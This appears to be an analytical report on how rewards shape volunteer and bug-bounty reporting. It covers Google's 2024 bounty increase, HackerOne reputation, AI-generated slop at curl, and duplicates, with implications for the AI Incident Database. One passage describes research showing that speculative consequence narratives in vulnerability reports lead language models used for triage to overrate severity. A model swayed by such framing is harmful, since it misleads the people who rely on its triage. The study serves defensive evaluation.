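The barnstars and the edelweiss were surprise awards for work already done. Nobody had told the recipients what would earn one, so they could not have padded their contributions to get it. In the contests, people knew the rules in advance and planned around them. Gallus also draws this distinction, and notes that an award given afterwards doesn't require an exact definition or measurement of performance. A committee can honour someone for a careful piece of research that a points system would have missed.

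Editors eventually come to expect awards that began as a surprise. The edelweiss had a public page, and winners could hope for a second and third star. Wikipedia editors all know that barnstars exist. These awards stayed hard to game because no published number of edits would earn one. Gallus warns that they also have to stay rare, because an award that everyone gets soon means little.

Announced rewards can also work. Gallus cites an experiment by Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis in which the promise of a medal encouraged people to give blood, but only if the medal was awarded in public. Blood donation suits this kind of reward because a clinic can test every donation and a donor can't split one donation into ten. Reports of AI failures are more like Wikipedia edits, because people can produce them quickly and with widely varying care.

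Missing out on an award also feels different from ranking low on a leaderboard. Gallus could give awards to newcomers at random only because those who missed out didn't know it. A committee chose the winners of the higher stars, because people who had worked for a second star and failed to get it might have lost heart. A leaderboard shows everyone exactly who is ahead of them. It can also discourage the leaders, since people who learn that they contribute more than average may decide they have done enough.

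An incident leaderboard is much closer to the WikiCup than to a barnstar, because submitters know in advance what adds to their tally. Unlike in the photo contest, AIID editors review each submission first, but a thin report that passes still counts as much as a thorough one. The experiments with barnstars and edelweiss awards therefore only weakly support the leaderboard, even though they are the best evidence that recognition motivates volunteers.

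The Wikipedia findings are better support for thanking people individually, as the AIID already does for some large contributors. Gallus's results suggest that thanking a first-time submitter might be more promising than thanking someone who has submitted hundreds of incidents. Wikipedia editors are easy to thank because every registered editor has a page where others can leave a message. A reporter who submits a link without a name or an address is harder to reach.

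## Do higher bug bounties bring better reports or only more?

Higher bounties seem to bring better reports of software vulnerabilities, and only somewhat more of them. The best evidence comes from Google, which roughly tripled its top rewards in 2024. But this evidence covers only the reports Google accepted, so it can't show whether the extra money also attracted more bad ones.

### How a bug bounty works

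A company publishes a scope, which lists the websites and software that outsiders may test. Someone who finds a vulnerability (a "hunter") sends the company a private report, usually with steps to reproduce the problem, so that engineers can fix it before attackers learn of it. Reviewers check whether the problem is real, in scope and serious. The company then pays the first person to report it.

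At Google, a security engineer who accepts a report files a bug with the product's team, and a panel sets the reward. One report can lead to several bugs, but most reports lead to none. Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study of bounties.

Platforms such as HackerOne also give hunters a reputation score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, list how the outcome of a report changes the score:

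| Outcome | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Resolved (valid and fixed) | +7 |
| Informative (useful, but needs no action) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

In the threshold model, this works like a penalty for bad reports. Suppose a report takes no effort to write and will end up either resolved, which earns 7 points, or not applicable, which loses 5. If p is the chance that it is resolved, a hunter who cares only about points gains on average by submitting when 7p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means p must be above 5/12, or about 42 percent. The AIID's leaderboard has no such penalty.

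Some bug bounty programmes are public, and others are private, open only to invited hunters. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found in *Hacking for good* that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. In one of their regressions, public programmes received only about one more valid report a month than private ones, and the typical programme received four. The comparison is rough, because companies tend to go public once they are happy with a private programme. But it suggests that opening a programme to everyone adds much more work sorting reports than it adds valid reports.

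### Google's pay rise

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main bounty programme since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for its least important systems about the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses this change to study how bug hunters respond to higher rewards. Wang, Banchio and colleagues did the work at Google with internal data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

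They counted 957 vulnerabilities found by 487 hunters between January 2023 and December 2024, after merging duplicates and leaving out bugs from special grants and events. For comparison, they used 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programmes, one for abuse and one for open-source software, whose published rewards had not changed.

The main programme received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the pay rise and 48.3 after it, an increase of 12.9 (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0), or 37 percent. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5, an increase of 11 percent.

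To separate the effect of higher bounties from growth that was already under way, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between the two. They estimated a jump of 10.1 bugs a month, but the confidence interval ran from −8.0 to 28.2, so the true effect on the total number of bugs could be zero.

The rise in the total also disappeared when they excluded bugs in Google Cloud, which got its own bounty programme in October 2024. This check has problems too, because Cloud had supplied about 40 percent of the earlier bugs and a large grant in December drew some of the best hunters away from the main programme. Still, there is no firm evidence that higher pay increased the total.

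The evidence is stronger for high-value bugs, which Wang and colleagues identified in three ways. A bug's *tier* depends on how important the affected system is, with Tier 0 at the top. Its *severity* depends on how much damage the attack could do. Reviewers mark exceptionally good reports as *high merit*.

All three kinds of high-value bug became more common, while the comparison programmes showed no significant change. Tier 0 bugs increased by three a month, from a baseline that the published shares imply was one every three months. They were the only category with a statistically significant jump in July. High-merit reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, but their jump narrowly missed significance.

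The higher rewards seem to have changed where hunters looked more than how severe the bugs they found were. Tier 0 and Tier 1 bugs made up a larger share of the total after the increase, and the share in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by half. The share of high-severity bugs hardly changed.

Part of the shift between tiers could come from relabelling. When Google raised its rewards, it also rewrote the categories in its reward table. The top category changed from applications that permit taking over a Google account to "Tier 0 domains" and bugs with global impact. If reviewers were stricter or looser about tiers afterwards, the counts would change even if the bugs did not. Relabelling tiers would not explain the increase in high-merit reports, though.

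### How strongly did hunters respond?

An elasticity measures how much the supply of something changes when its price changes. Wang and colleagues define it as

η = (percentage change in bugs per month) / (percentage change in average reward per bug)

The total number of bugs per month rose by 36.6 percent, while the average reward rose by 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175. The elasticity is therefore about 0.21 (36.6/177), so doubling the average reward was associated with about 21 percent more bugs.

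The results were very different for different kinds of bug:

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

An elasticity above 1 means that the number of bugs grows faster than the reward. Only the Tier 0 interval lies entirely above 1, and it is extremely wide because Google received roughly six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change. This is too little data to justify expecting a sevenfold response elsewhere. The response was weaker in the severity result, where the average reward more than tripled but the number of bugs rose by only 55 percent.

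These elasticities use the rewards Google paid, which depend on what people find as well as on the published amounts. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76 percent even though the published amounts stayed the same. Either the mix of bugs must have changed, or reviewers must have become more generous within the published limits. The elasticities therefore give only a rough idea of what would happen if another organiser changed its published amounts.

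A low elasticity makes extra bugs expensive, because the company also pays more for the bugs it would have received anyway. Google's average monthly cost in this programme was about $53,000 before the change (35.4 × $1,507) and $202,000 after it (48.3 × $4,175). Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each of the 12.9 additional bugs cost about $11,500, almost three times the new average reward. That could still be worth paying if one of them would have let an attacker take over millions of accounts.

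### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues also found that hunters who had taken part before the pay rise contributed significantly more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs afterwards. These hunters' share of all bugs was about the same as in earlier periods, so higher pay seems to have redirected them towards more valuable targets.

The number of first-time submitters stayed roughly constant, but the newcomers after July 2024 included a small group who found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None had moved from Google's other bounty programmes. They may have come from other companies' programmes, or worked harder because the pay was better.

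Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of bug hunter. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. Incidental hunters come across a bug while using a product, and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile. Paying them more than that makes little difference.

A bounty for flaws in a language model can attract professionals, who might look for more serious flaws if those paid better. Most people who send news articles to the AIID are probably more like incidental hunters. Finding an article about a robotaxi takes no rare skill, so higher pay for such submissions would bring out less unused skill.

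The study covers only the first six months after the change, and a difficult vulnerability can take months to find. The total kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year. Hunters may have found the easier ones first. By then, other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for hunting bugs had spread, so the causes are hard to separate.

### The reports Google rejected

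Wang and colleagues counted the bugs that Google accepted but did not publish how many reports it rejected before and after it raised its bounties, so the share of reports that were valid could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The threshold model predicts that higher rewards make reports with a lower chance of success worth submitting. If a report takes $50 worth of effort and there is no penalty for being wrong, it needs at least a 3.3 percent chance of success to be worth submitting when the average reward is $1,507, but only 1.2 percent when the average reward is $4,175.

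The steady number of newcomers is mild evidence against a large increase in bad reports. Wang and colleagues counted every newcomer who submitted a report, and the vast majority never found a real bug. If higher pay had attracted many people hoping to get lucky, this number should have risen. But the same people could each have sent more reports, which Google's engineers would still have had to read.

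Google could settle this by publishing its monthly totals of submitted and rejected reports. Until then, the study supports paying more for important vulnerabilities, but it leaves out one of the main drawbacks.

### Estimates from other programmes

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounties was between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. In their main regressions, doubling the average bounty was associated with about half an additional valid report per month.

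This is close to Google's overall figure of 0.21. The studies seem to conflict only when Sridhar and Ng's estimate for all valid reports is compared with Google's estimate for Tier 0. HackerOne staff told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced hunters care least about pay and the best hunters care more. That would also explain why Google's pay rise had its clearest effect on difficult bugs.

Sridhar and Ng think their own estimate is too low because they could not control for severity. If a programme pays $200 for each of four minor bugs in one month and $2,000 for one serious bug in the next, its average bounty rises tenfold and its number of reports falls, even though its prices haven't changed. Months like these make hunters look less responsive to money than they are. Google's deliberate price change is better evidence, though its average reward also partly reflects the severity of the bugs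 reported.

A company that raises its rewards may also draw bug hunters away from other companies. Maillart and colleagues found that for each new programme launched on HackerOne in a given month, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng objected that the causation could run the other way, since companies might start programmes when existing ones are doing well. But new programmes would then coincide with more reports elsewhere, which would hide competition rather than falsely suggest it.

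Sridhar and Ng tried to avoid the problem by using news of data breaches, which can prompt companies to start programmes. They found that new programmes had no statistically significant effect on existing ones. Their sample also included private programmes, which may keep a more stable group of hunters. But the result is fragile, because Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes reduced reports to existing ones.

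If hunters move between programmes, one company's elasticity overstates the effect of every company raising its pay. Google's was the only large programme to raise rewards in the months Wang and colleagues studied, so it became more attractive relative to the others. Similarly, a new prize for reporting AI failures might partly move reports from one database to another. That would look like success to the organiser, even if the public learned of few additional failures.

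### What hunters say they want

Sridhar and Ng's conclusion that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money doesn't follow from the low elasticity. An elasticity measures how people respond to a change in pay, and someone who works only for money may be unable to find more bugs when bounties rise.

When researchers asked hunters directly, money came first. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They converted the ratings into weights, with these results for the benefits of bug hunting:

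| Benefit | Weight |
|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 |
| Learning | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 |
| Career | 0.091 |
| Community | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 0.048 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 |

The probability that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's weight divided by the sum of both weights. The probability of rating money above reputation is 0.191/(0.191 + 0.048), or 80 percent. For money above learning, it is only 53 percent.

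When choosing between programmes, hunters put scope ahead of pay, mainly because a wider scope gives them more places to find bugs. This makes sense even for a hunter who wants only money, since ten $300 bugs are worth more than a small chance at $5,000. It also helps explain the low elasticity, because the bounty per bug is only one factor in a hunter's expected earnings.

Slow or missing replies were the biggest complaint. An organiser with a limited budget might therefore do better to hire another reviewer than to raise rewards, although none of these studies tested that directly. Volunteers who report to an incident database with a long queue might value a quick reply more than a place on a list.

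In self-reports, people may not like to admit that they care about status, and the survey reached mostly people who were already active. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since eight of the 24 interviewees said something other than money mattered more to them.

### Exaggerated severity

Bounties usually pay more for severe vulnerabilities, which gives hunters a reason to exaggerate. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Narratives Mislead* that reports routinely describe what a flaw *could* lead to as well as what the hunter demonstrated. They tested whether these descriptions of possible consequences mislead language models that companies might use for triage.

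In one study, eight language models scored the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and open-source software. The hunter and the software's maintainers had already agreed on a score from 0 to 10 for each report. The models rated at least 45 percent of the reports too high with every prompting method. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

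In one case, a hunter reported a flaw that lets attackers overwrite files, and added that attackers could use it to plant malicious code. The agreed score included no loss of confidential data, but every model that gave a usable rating rated that loss as high. A reviewer in a hurry might make the same mistake. A hunter who knows this can get a higher rating by speculating about consequences, without writing anything false.

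This is only indirect evidence of exaggeration, because Feng and colleagues measured the models' errors rather than the hunters' honesty. The agreed scores are also disputable. On three of four reports they examined closely, Huntr's score differed from the one in the US government's vulnerability database. One flaw let people change an account's email address without a password. Huntr scored it 8.1 and the government database scored it 3.5. The higher score was based on an account takeover that the hunter had never claimed.

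Hunters often complain that companies downgrade their findings. Sixteen of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. Such disputes would be common whether hunters exaggerated severity or companies understated it to save money.

A better test would compare the severity hunters first claimed with the severity reviewers settled on, before and after a bounty increase. In Google's data, reviewers assign the severity, which limits the influence of exaggerated claims but doesn't remove it, since reviewers start from the hunter's account. AIID editors are more vulnerable to a source's speculation about harm because they can't reproduce the event.

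### Does reputation motivate separately from money?

Reputation scores are hard to separate from money because a good score can lead to paid work. Five interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that reputation helped them get invitations to private programmes, which many hunters prefer because they expect less competition there. Hunters rated these invitations among the more useful features of a platform and the reputation system itself among the least useful, so they seem to value the score mostly for the invitations it helps them get.

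A good reputation may also make reviewers more lenient. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of similar HackerOne reports that had different outcomes. The hunter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60 percent of the pairs, and the hunter with the lower reputation did in 25 percent. In the rest, the two hunters had equal reputation scores.

Some of this is probably favouritism, but the comparison exaggerates it. Hunters earn reputation by getting reports accepted, so those with high scores may write more convincing reports or choose better targets. The paired reports could also concern different companies, so opposite decisions could both be right. In one pair, two hunters reported the same weakness with nearly identical demonstrations. Palo Alto Software fixed it for a hunter with 8,342 points, while Kubernetes, a software project, told a hunter with 44 points that it had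 little impact on its site.

Some evidence suggests that publicity matters little on its own. Hunters who mainly wanted fame should prefer famous companies, but Sridhar and Ng estimated that a company with many Twitter followers (at the 75th percentile) gets only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one with few (at the 25th). However, HackerOne reports that hunters become much more active when a company starts publishing its vulnerabilities. They may be seeking credit, or they may be learning from other people's reports, which 18 of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said they did.

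None of these studies changed a leaderboard while keeping pay the same, so there is no good estimate of how much bug hunters value rank alone. If hunters care little about reputation even when it can earn them money, they are unlikely to report AI incidents for a place on the AIID's leaderboard, which offers no private invitations or paid work. But bounty hunters are probably more interested in money than volunteers are, and the Wikipedia experiments are a better guide to how volunteers respond to recognition.

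## What happened to bug bounties when AI made reports cheap?

AI-written reports overloaded several bug bounties in 2025 and 2026. False reports caused the overload at first, but later, at least at curl, there were too many true ones to handle. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has published figures from before and after the change, which can be used to check how much the money mattered.

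### curl while it still paid

By January 2026, curl had paid about $101,000 for 86 vulnerabilities. The five most recent payments were four of $505 and one of $2,540. curl's *Project status dashboard* shows how many reports the project received through HackerOne. Stenberg calls worthless reports written by AI "AI slop".

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed | Marked as AI slop |
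|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 231 | 24 | 10% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28% | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 18% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 13% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 7% | 37 |
| January 1–25, 2026 | 25 | 0 so far | – | 4 |

From 2019 to 2024 curl confirmed 76 of 500 reports, or just over 15 percent. By early July 2025 the rate for that year was about 5 percent (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). The full-year rate for 2025 was 6.6 percent, slightly better than the "under 5 percent" people often cite.

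From 2024 to 2025, reports rose by 95 and confirmed vulnerabilities rose by one. This is close to what the threshold model predicts when reports take less effort to write and the reward stays the same. However, the maintainers marked only 31 more reports as AI slop than in 2024. Stenberg also complained about "human slop", meaning bad reports that he often suspected, but couldn't prove, an AI had written.

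AI can't explain the whole decline, because the share of confirmed reports fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, when the maintainers marked very few reports as slop. Hunters may have found the easier vulnerabilities first, as Maillart and colleagues' study of other bounties would suggest.

False reports took a long time to check. Stenberg works on curl full time and could spare three hours for one, but some of the other reviewers might have only three hours a week for the project. In one week, the team received eight such reports. HackerOne's reputation penalties didn't help much, since someone with a new account has almost no reputation to lose.

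Other open-source projects that paid bounties saw no increase in reports in 2025. Their reporters could use the same AI tools, so a bounty and cheap AI were not enough to cause a flood of reports. curl may have attracted more because it is so well known, but this is a guess.

### After the payments ended

When curl ended its bounty, the project said in its new policy that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The maintainers moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so any change in reports in February 2026 is hard to attribute to the end of payment. Only eight reports arrived while they used GitHub, and one was a real vulnerability.

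In *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wondered whether the switch to GitHub had caused part of the drop. The next few days suggested that it had. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of February 27, 2026, he wrote that new reports came in immediately after curl returned to HackerOne without restoring the bounty, as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen. In his March 13 email, he noted that nobody had asked about the missing reward.

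By mid-April 2026, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average (*Daniel's week*, April 18, 2026). In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate, with 15 to 16 percent of reports confirmed. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*).

Ending the bounty therefore did not reduce the number of reports. Most of the doubling had happened while curl was still paying, since it received 25 reports in the first 25 days of January, roughly the same rate as in April and May after payments ended. Volume might have kept rising if curl had gone on paying, so the money could still have had some effect.

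### Did ending the bounty improve the reports?

Ending the bounty should have made people more selective about what they reported. Someone who sends dozens of doubtful reports hoping that one will earn $505 has little reason to continue when the only reward is credit. The fall in AI slop fits this explanation.

But AI tools improved at the same time. When somebody asked what had changed in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That month, an AI code analyser listed almost 100 possible problems in curl, and he estimated that 80 to 90 percent were accurate (*Daniel's week* of March 20, 2026).

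The curl project also received good AI-assisted reports while it was still paying bounties. According to *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025, curl had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by people using AI tools.

Other projects saw a similar improvement. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether anyone else was getting more and better reports, and people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision to stop paying for reports cannot explain the improvement at other projects.

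The mix of reports is further evidence that reporters had better tools. bagder counted 520 reports in curl's first six years on HackerOne, of which 15 percent were vulnerabilities and another 20 percent were ordinary bugs. In 2026 the share of vulnerabilities was about the same, but ordinary bugs made up about 43 percent. The share of reports that identified a real problem rose from 35 percent to nearly 60 percent. If ending the bounty had only driven away careless reporters, curl should have received fewer reports, with a mix more like the old one.

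Better tools therefore probably explain most of the recovery. Ending the bounty may have helped by keeping away some of the people who had been sending slop, but curl's figures can't show how many.

Curl still credits people who find real vulnerabilities, so its case is a test of removing money but not recognition. AI companies also have their own reasons to test famous software. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open-source projects. An Anthropic employee had already used it to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability in three years. Curl learned about the vulnerability in September 2026 without offering a bounty.

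### The paying programmes that paused

In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software. That same month, curl returned to HackerOne without paying for reports. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

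At about the same time, Stenberg wrote that slop reports to curl had practically disappeared. If better AI tools were enough to get rid of bad reports, Google should have benefited too, so the contrast is some evidence that money still attracts people who send in whatever a model produces.

It is weak support, though, partly because "not valid" can mean different things. Even in its good months, curl found that about 84 percent of reports did not describe a vulnerability. A programme that counted only confirmed vulnerabilities as valid could truthfully call the vast majority of those reports invalid, although many identified real bugs. Google gave no figures, so it is unclear whether its reports were worse than curl's or just judged by a stricter standard.

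The programmes also differ in ways other than payment. Google's covered many projects, and its acceptance rules depended on the project's importance and the type of vulnerability, so a reporter using an automated tool had more ways to make a mistake. A better comparison would vary the payment within a single programme. Google could come close to this if it reopened the programme with different rewards and published how many reports it accepted and rejected. It has promised an update in early 2027.

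Google also kept other bounties open and pointed researchers to a programme that rewards improvements to its open-source projects. The Internet Bug Bounty's pause is even harder to interpret. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the suspensions at HackerOne and Google to growing pressure from AI-accelerated reports, but that pressure could come from false reports or from true ones arriving faster than volunteers can fix the bugs.

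### AI in ordinary bug reports

Liu and colleagues also provide the broadest evidence on whether AI makes reports worse. They studied 120,918 public bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026 in 100 randomly chosen popular projects and the Linux kernel. Language models did most of the classification, and human reviewers settled cases where two models disagreed.

Researchers identified AI involvement in 3,000 of the reports. Their share of all reports grew from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. In most of these 3,000 reports, a person had run into a problem and used AI to investigate it or write it up. AI discovered the bug in only 396 of them.

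Among reports that maintainers had clearly accepted or rejected, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. The difference of 0.37 percentage points was not statistically significant. For bugs that AI had discovered, the share of confirmed reports was about 11 percentage points lower, mostly because 62 percent of them never got a clear verdict, rather than because maintainers rejected more of them.

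The share of AI-involved reports that were valid also rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, again counting only those with a clear verdict. This supports Stenberg's view that the tools got better, since not all of the projects had just ended a bounty. But the share without a verdict rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. If maintainers increasingly left doubtful reports undecided, the real improvement was smaller.

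Reports were more likely to be valid when people used AI to investigate the bug. Using it to reproduce and test a bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds that the report was valid, which is the difference between a 50 percent chance and about a 69 percent chance. Using it to diagnose the problem was associated with 1.42 times the odds. Using it to write the report had no clear effect on validity, although AI-involved reports were more complete on average. A well-organised report is therefore weak evidence that AI has found a real bug.

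Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, after people had rerun every test and checked for common mistakes. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected two and had not yet decided on the rest. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of unchecked reports, and all the bugs came from fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs), which tends to produce failures that are easy to demonstrate.

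The study looked at public bug reports, not private bounty submissions, so it can't show what happens when money is involved. It also misses people who used AI without leaving any sign of it, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But it shows that a bug tracker doesn't inevitably fill with junk when AI makes reports easy to write.

### True reports can exhaust reviewers too

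A true report of a tiny flaw takes more work than a false report. A reviewer can close a false report after disproving it, but somebody has to judge how serious a real flaw is and fix it. If the flaw counts as a vulnerability, somebody also has to work out when it entered the code and write a public advisory.

The following example uses curl's percentages, but the hours are invented. Suppose a report with no real problem takes one hour, an ordinary bug three and a vulnerability ten:

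| Result | Hours each | Per 100 reports, 2019 to early 2025 | Per 100 reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary bug | 3 | 20 | 43 |
| No real problem | 1 | 65 | 41 |
| Total hours | | 275 | 330 |

The better batch of reports takes 20 percent more work, and in 2026 reports were also arriving several times as fast. Stenberg spent almost all his days on security reports that spring, and his wife began to worry about his working hours. He preferred these reports to slop but still found them a burden.

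AI tools are good at finding problems no user has ever run into. Stenberg complains that they try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and that the people running the tools then call every small discrepancy a vulnerability. The curl project can't ignore real vulnerabilities, even minor ones. If it refuses to give one an official number, the person who reported it can appeal, and somebody else may assign the number.

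In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Only 11 percent of the reports identified vulnerabilities, a rate similar to that of the bounty's worst days, but 91 percent identified a real problem of some kind.

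The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11 percent is not fully comparable with earlier rates. An organiser can change the validity rate by redefining what separates a minor vulnerability from a bug, even if the reports stay the same.

A human reviewer with AI tools can produce a similar mix. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI, according to *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the curl project confirmed one as a vulnerability. Most of the others were bugs or unclear documentation, and a few were false alarms.

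### A month without reports

curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that they felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He received about one report by private email and ignored it.

They feared that a month's worth of reports, about 30 at the spring rate, would arrive when the form reopened on August 3. The first came within 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg's weekly emails from August 2026. Most of the other expected reporters seem to have lost interest, gone elsewhere or not looked at curl in July.

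The pause worked well for the maintainers, but nobody knows whether the missing reports included a serious flaw. Curl received the report of the high-severity vulnerability six weeks after the form reopened. If the finder had discovered it in early July, the fix would have had to wait.

The relief was also temporary, and by October curl was again receiving a flood of reports. Stenberg said the key maintainers were strained and overloaded. From October 26 curl required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. The rule covers nearly all reports, since more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. It gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, which Stenberg accepts in exchange for the help.

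### What this would mean for incident editors

False reports could do more damage to the AI Incident Database than they did to curl. A curl reviewer can test the code, but a database editor has to rely on published sources. AI makes it easy to write a plausible article about an event that never happened. An editor can easily reject a submission with no source but might accept one that cites a fabricated local news story, and researchers could then count the false incident for years.

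AI could also help editors by searching for independent coverage or checking whether a quoted court case exists. The findings on bug reports suggest that submitters would do more good by using AI to check the event than by using it to write a longer description.

Reports of true but minor incidents would strain editors' capacity. If someone used an AI agent to submit all of the roughly 17,000 entries in the OECD's monitor to the AIID, and an editor spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take more than 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Many of the submissions could be accurate, and the leaderboard would count each accepted one in full, however minor.

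Editors could respond as curl did, by raising the minimum level of harm. But the number of recorded incidents would then fall even if AI had not become any safer, so editors would need to publish the date of the change. They also have less reason than curl to dismiss minor cases. Many of curl's trivial bugs had never affected anyone, whereas a wrongly refused refund has already cost somebody money, and a hundred such cases may reveal a pattern.

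However, an incident database could pause more safely than curl could. Its sources are mostly public, and recording a news article a month late doesn't leave billions of devices open to attack. The AIID's queue is also visible to everyone, so volunteers could sort new submissions during the break and leave the final decisions for when an editor returned.

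## When is a duplicate report waste, and when is it evidence?

A duplicate report is mostly waste when the receiver can confirm the failure without it, as a software company usually can by reproducing a bug. It is evidence when the receiver can't check the failure directly, as with most AI incidents, or wants to estimate how many failures nobody has found yet. Contests tend to produce more duplicates and make each one less informative.

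### The 30 to 40 percent figure

Contests create duplicates because people with similar tools look in the easiest places first, and in a bug bounty they can't see what others have already sent in. People also hurry because only the first reporter gets paid. Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) describes a jump in submissions at every launch, as researchers try to find problems before anyone else.

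People often say that 30 to 40 percent of bug bounty reports are duplicates. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) gives this range and cites a 2016 workshop paper. Bugcrowd marked 39.5 percent of submissions to public programmes and 32.1 percent of those to invitation-only programmes as duplicates between January 2013 and June 2015. These figures match the range so closely that they are probably its source. If so, the range is more than ten years old and describes 166 programmes on one platform.

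Bugcrowd received 21,677 submissions in the year to March 2016, according to the totals in eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds*. Of these, 7,088 (33 percent) were duplicates, down from 38 percent of all earlier submissions.

Programmes also differ much more in the number of duplicates per new finding than in the share of submissions that are duplicates. In Bugcrowd's public programmes, 18 percent of submissions were valid and new, so each new finding came with about 2.2 duplicates. In invitation-only programmes, 36.1 percent were valid and new, so each came with about 0.9 duplicates.

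*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) found a much lower rate. Of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities it examined, 12.7 percent had been discovered more than once (10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android). But this is a share of vulnerabilities, whereas the Bugcrowd figure is a share of reports, so they could both be right. If people report 100 vulnerabilities and 13 of them attract five extra reports each, only 13 percent of the vulnerabilities have duplicates, but 65 of the 165 reports (39 percent) are duplicates. The two figures also come from different kinds of software.

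### A larger crowd on the same targets

Many more people started looking for vulnerabilities during the pandemic, when many had lost their jobs or been sent home. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares Bugcrowd's submissions in March to May 2020 with the same months of other years. Total submissions rose from 21,157 in 2019 to 53,098 in 2020. In the table, "valid" includes correct reports of vulnerabilities that somebody else had already reported. The private figures are the platform's totals minus the public ones.

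| March to May | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active public programmes | 118 | 131 |
| Valid reports to public programmes | 5,417 | 17,429 |
| New vulnerabilities in public programmes | 1,109 | 1,145 |
| Active private programmes | 271 | 517 |
| Valid reports to private programmes | 4,108 | 8,435 |
| New vulnerabilities in private programmes | 2,335 | 3,087 |

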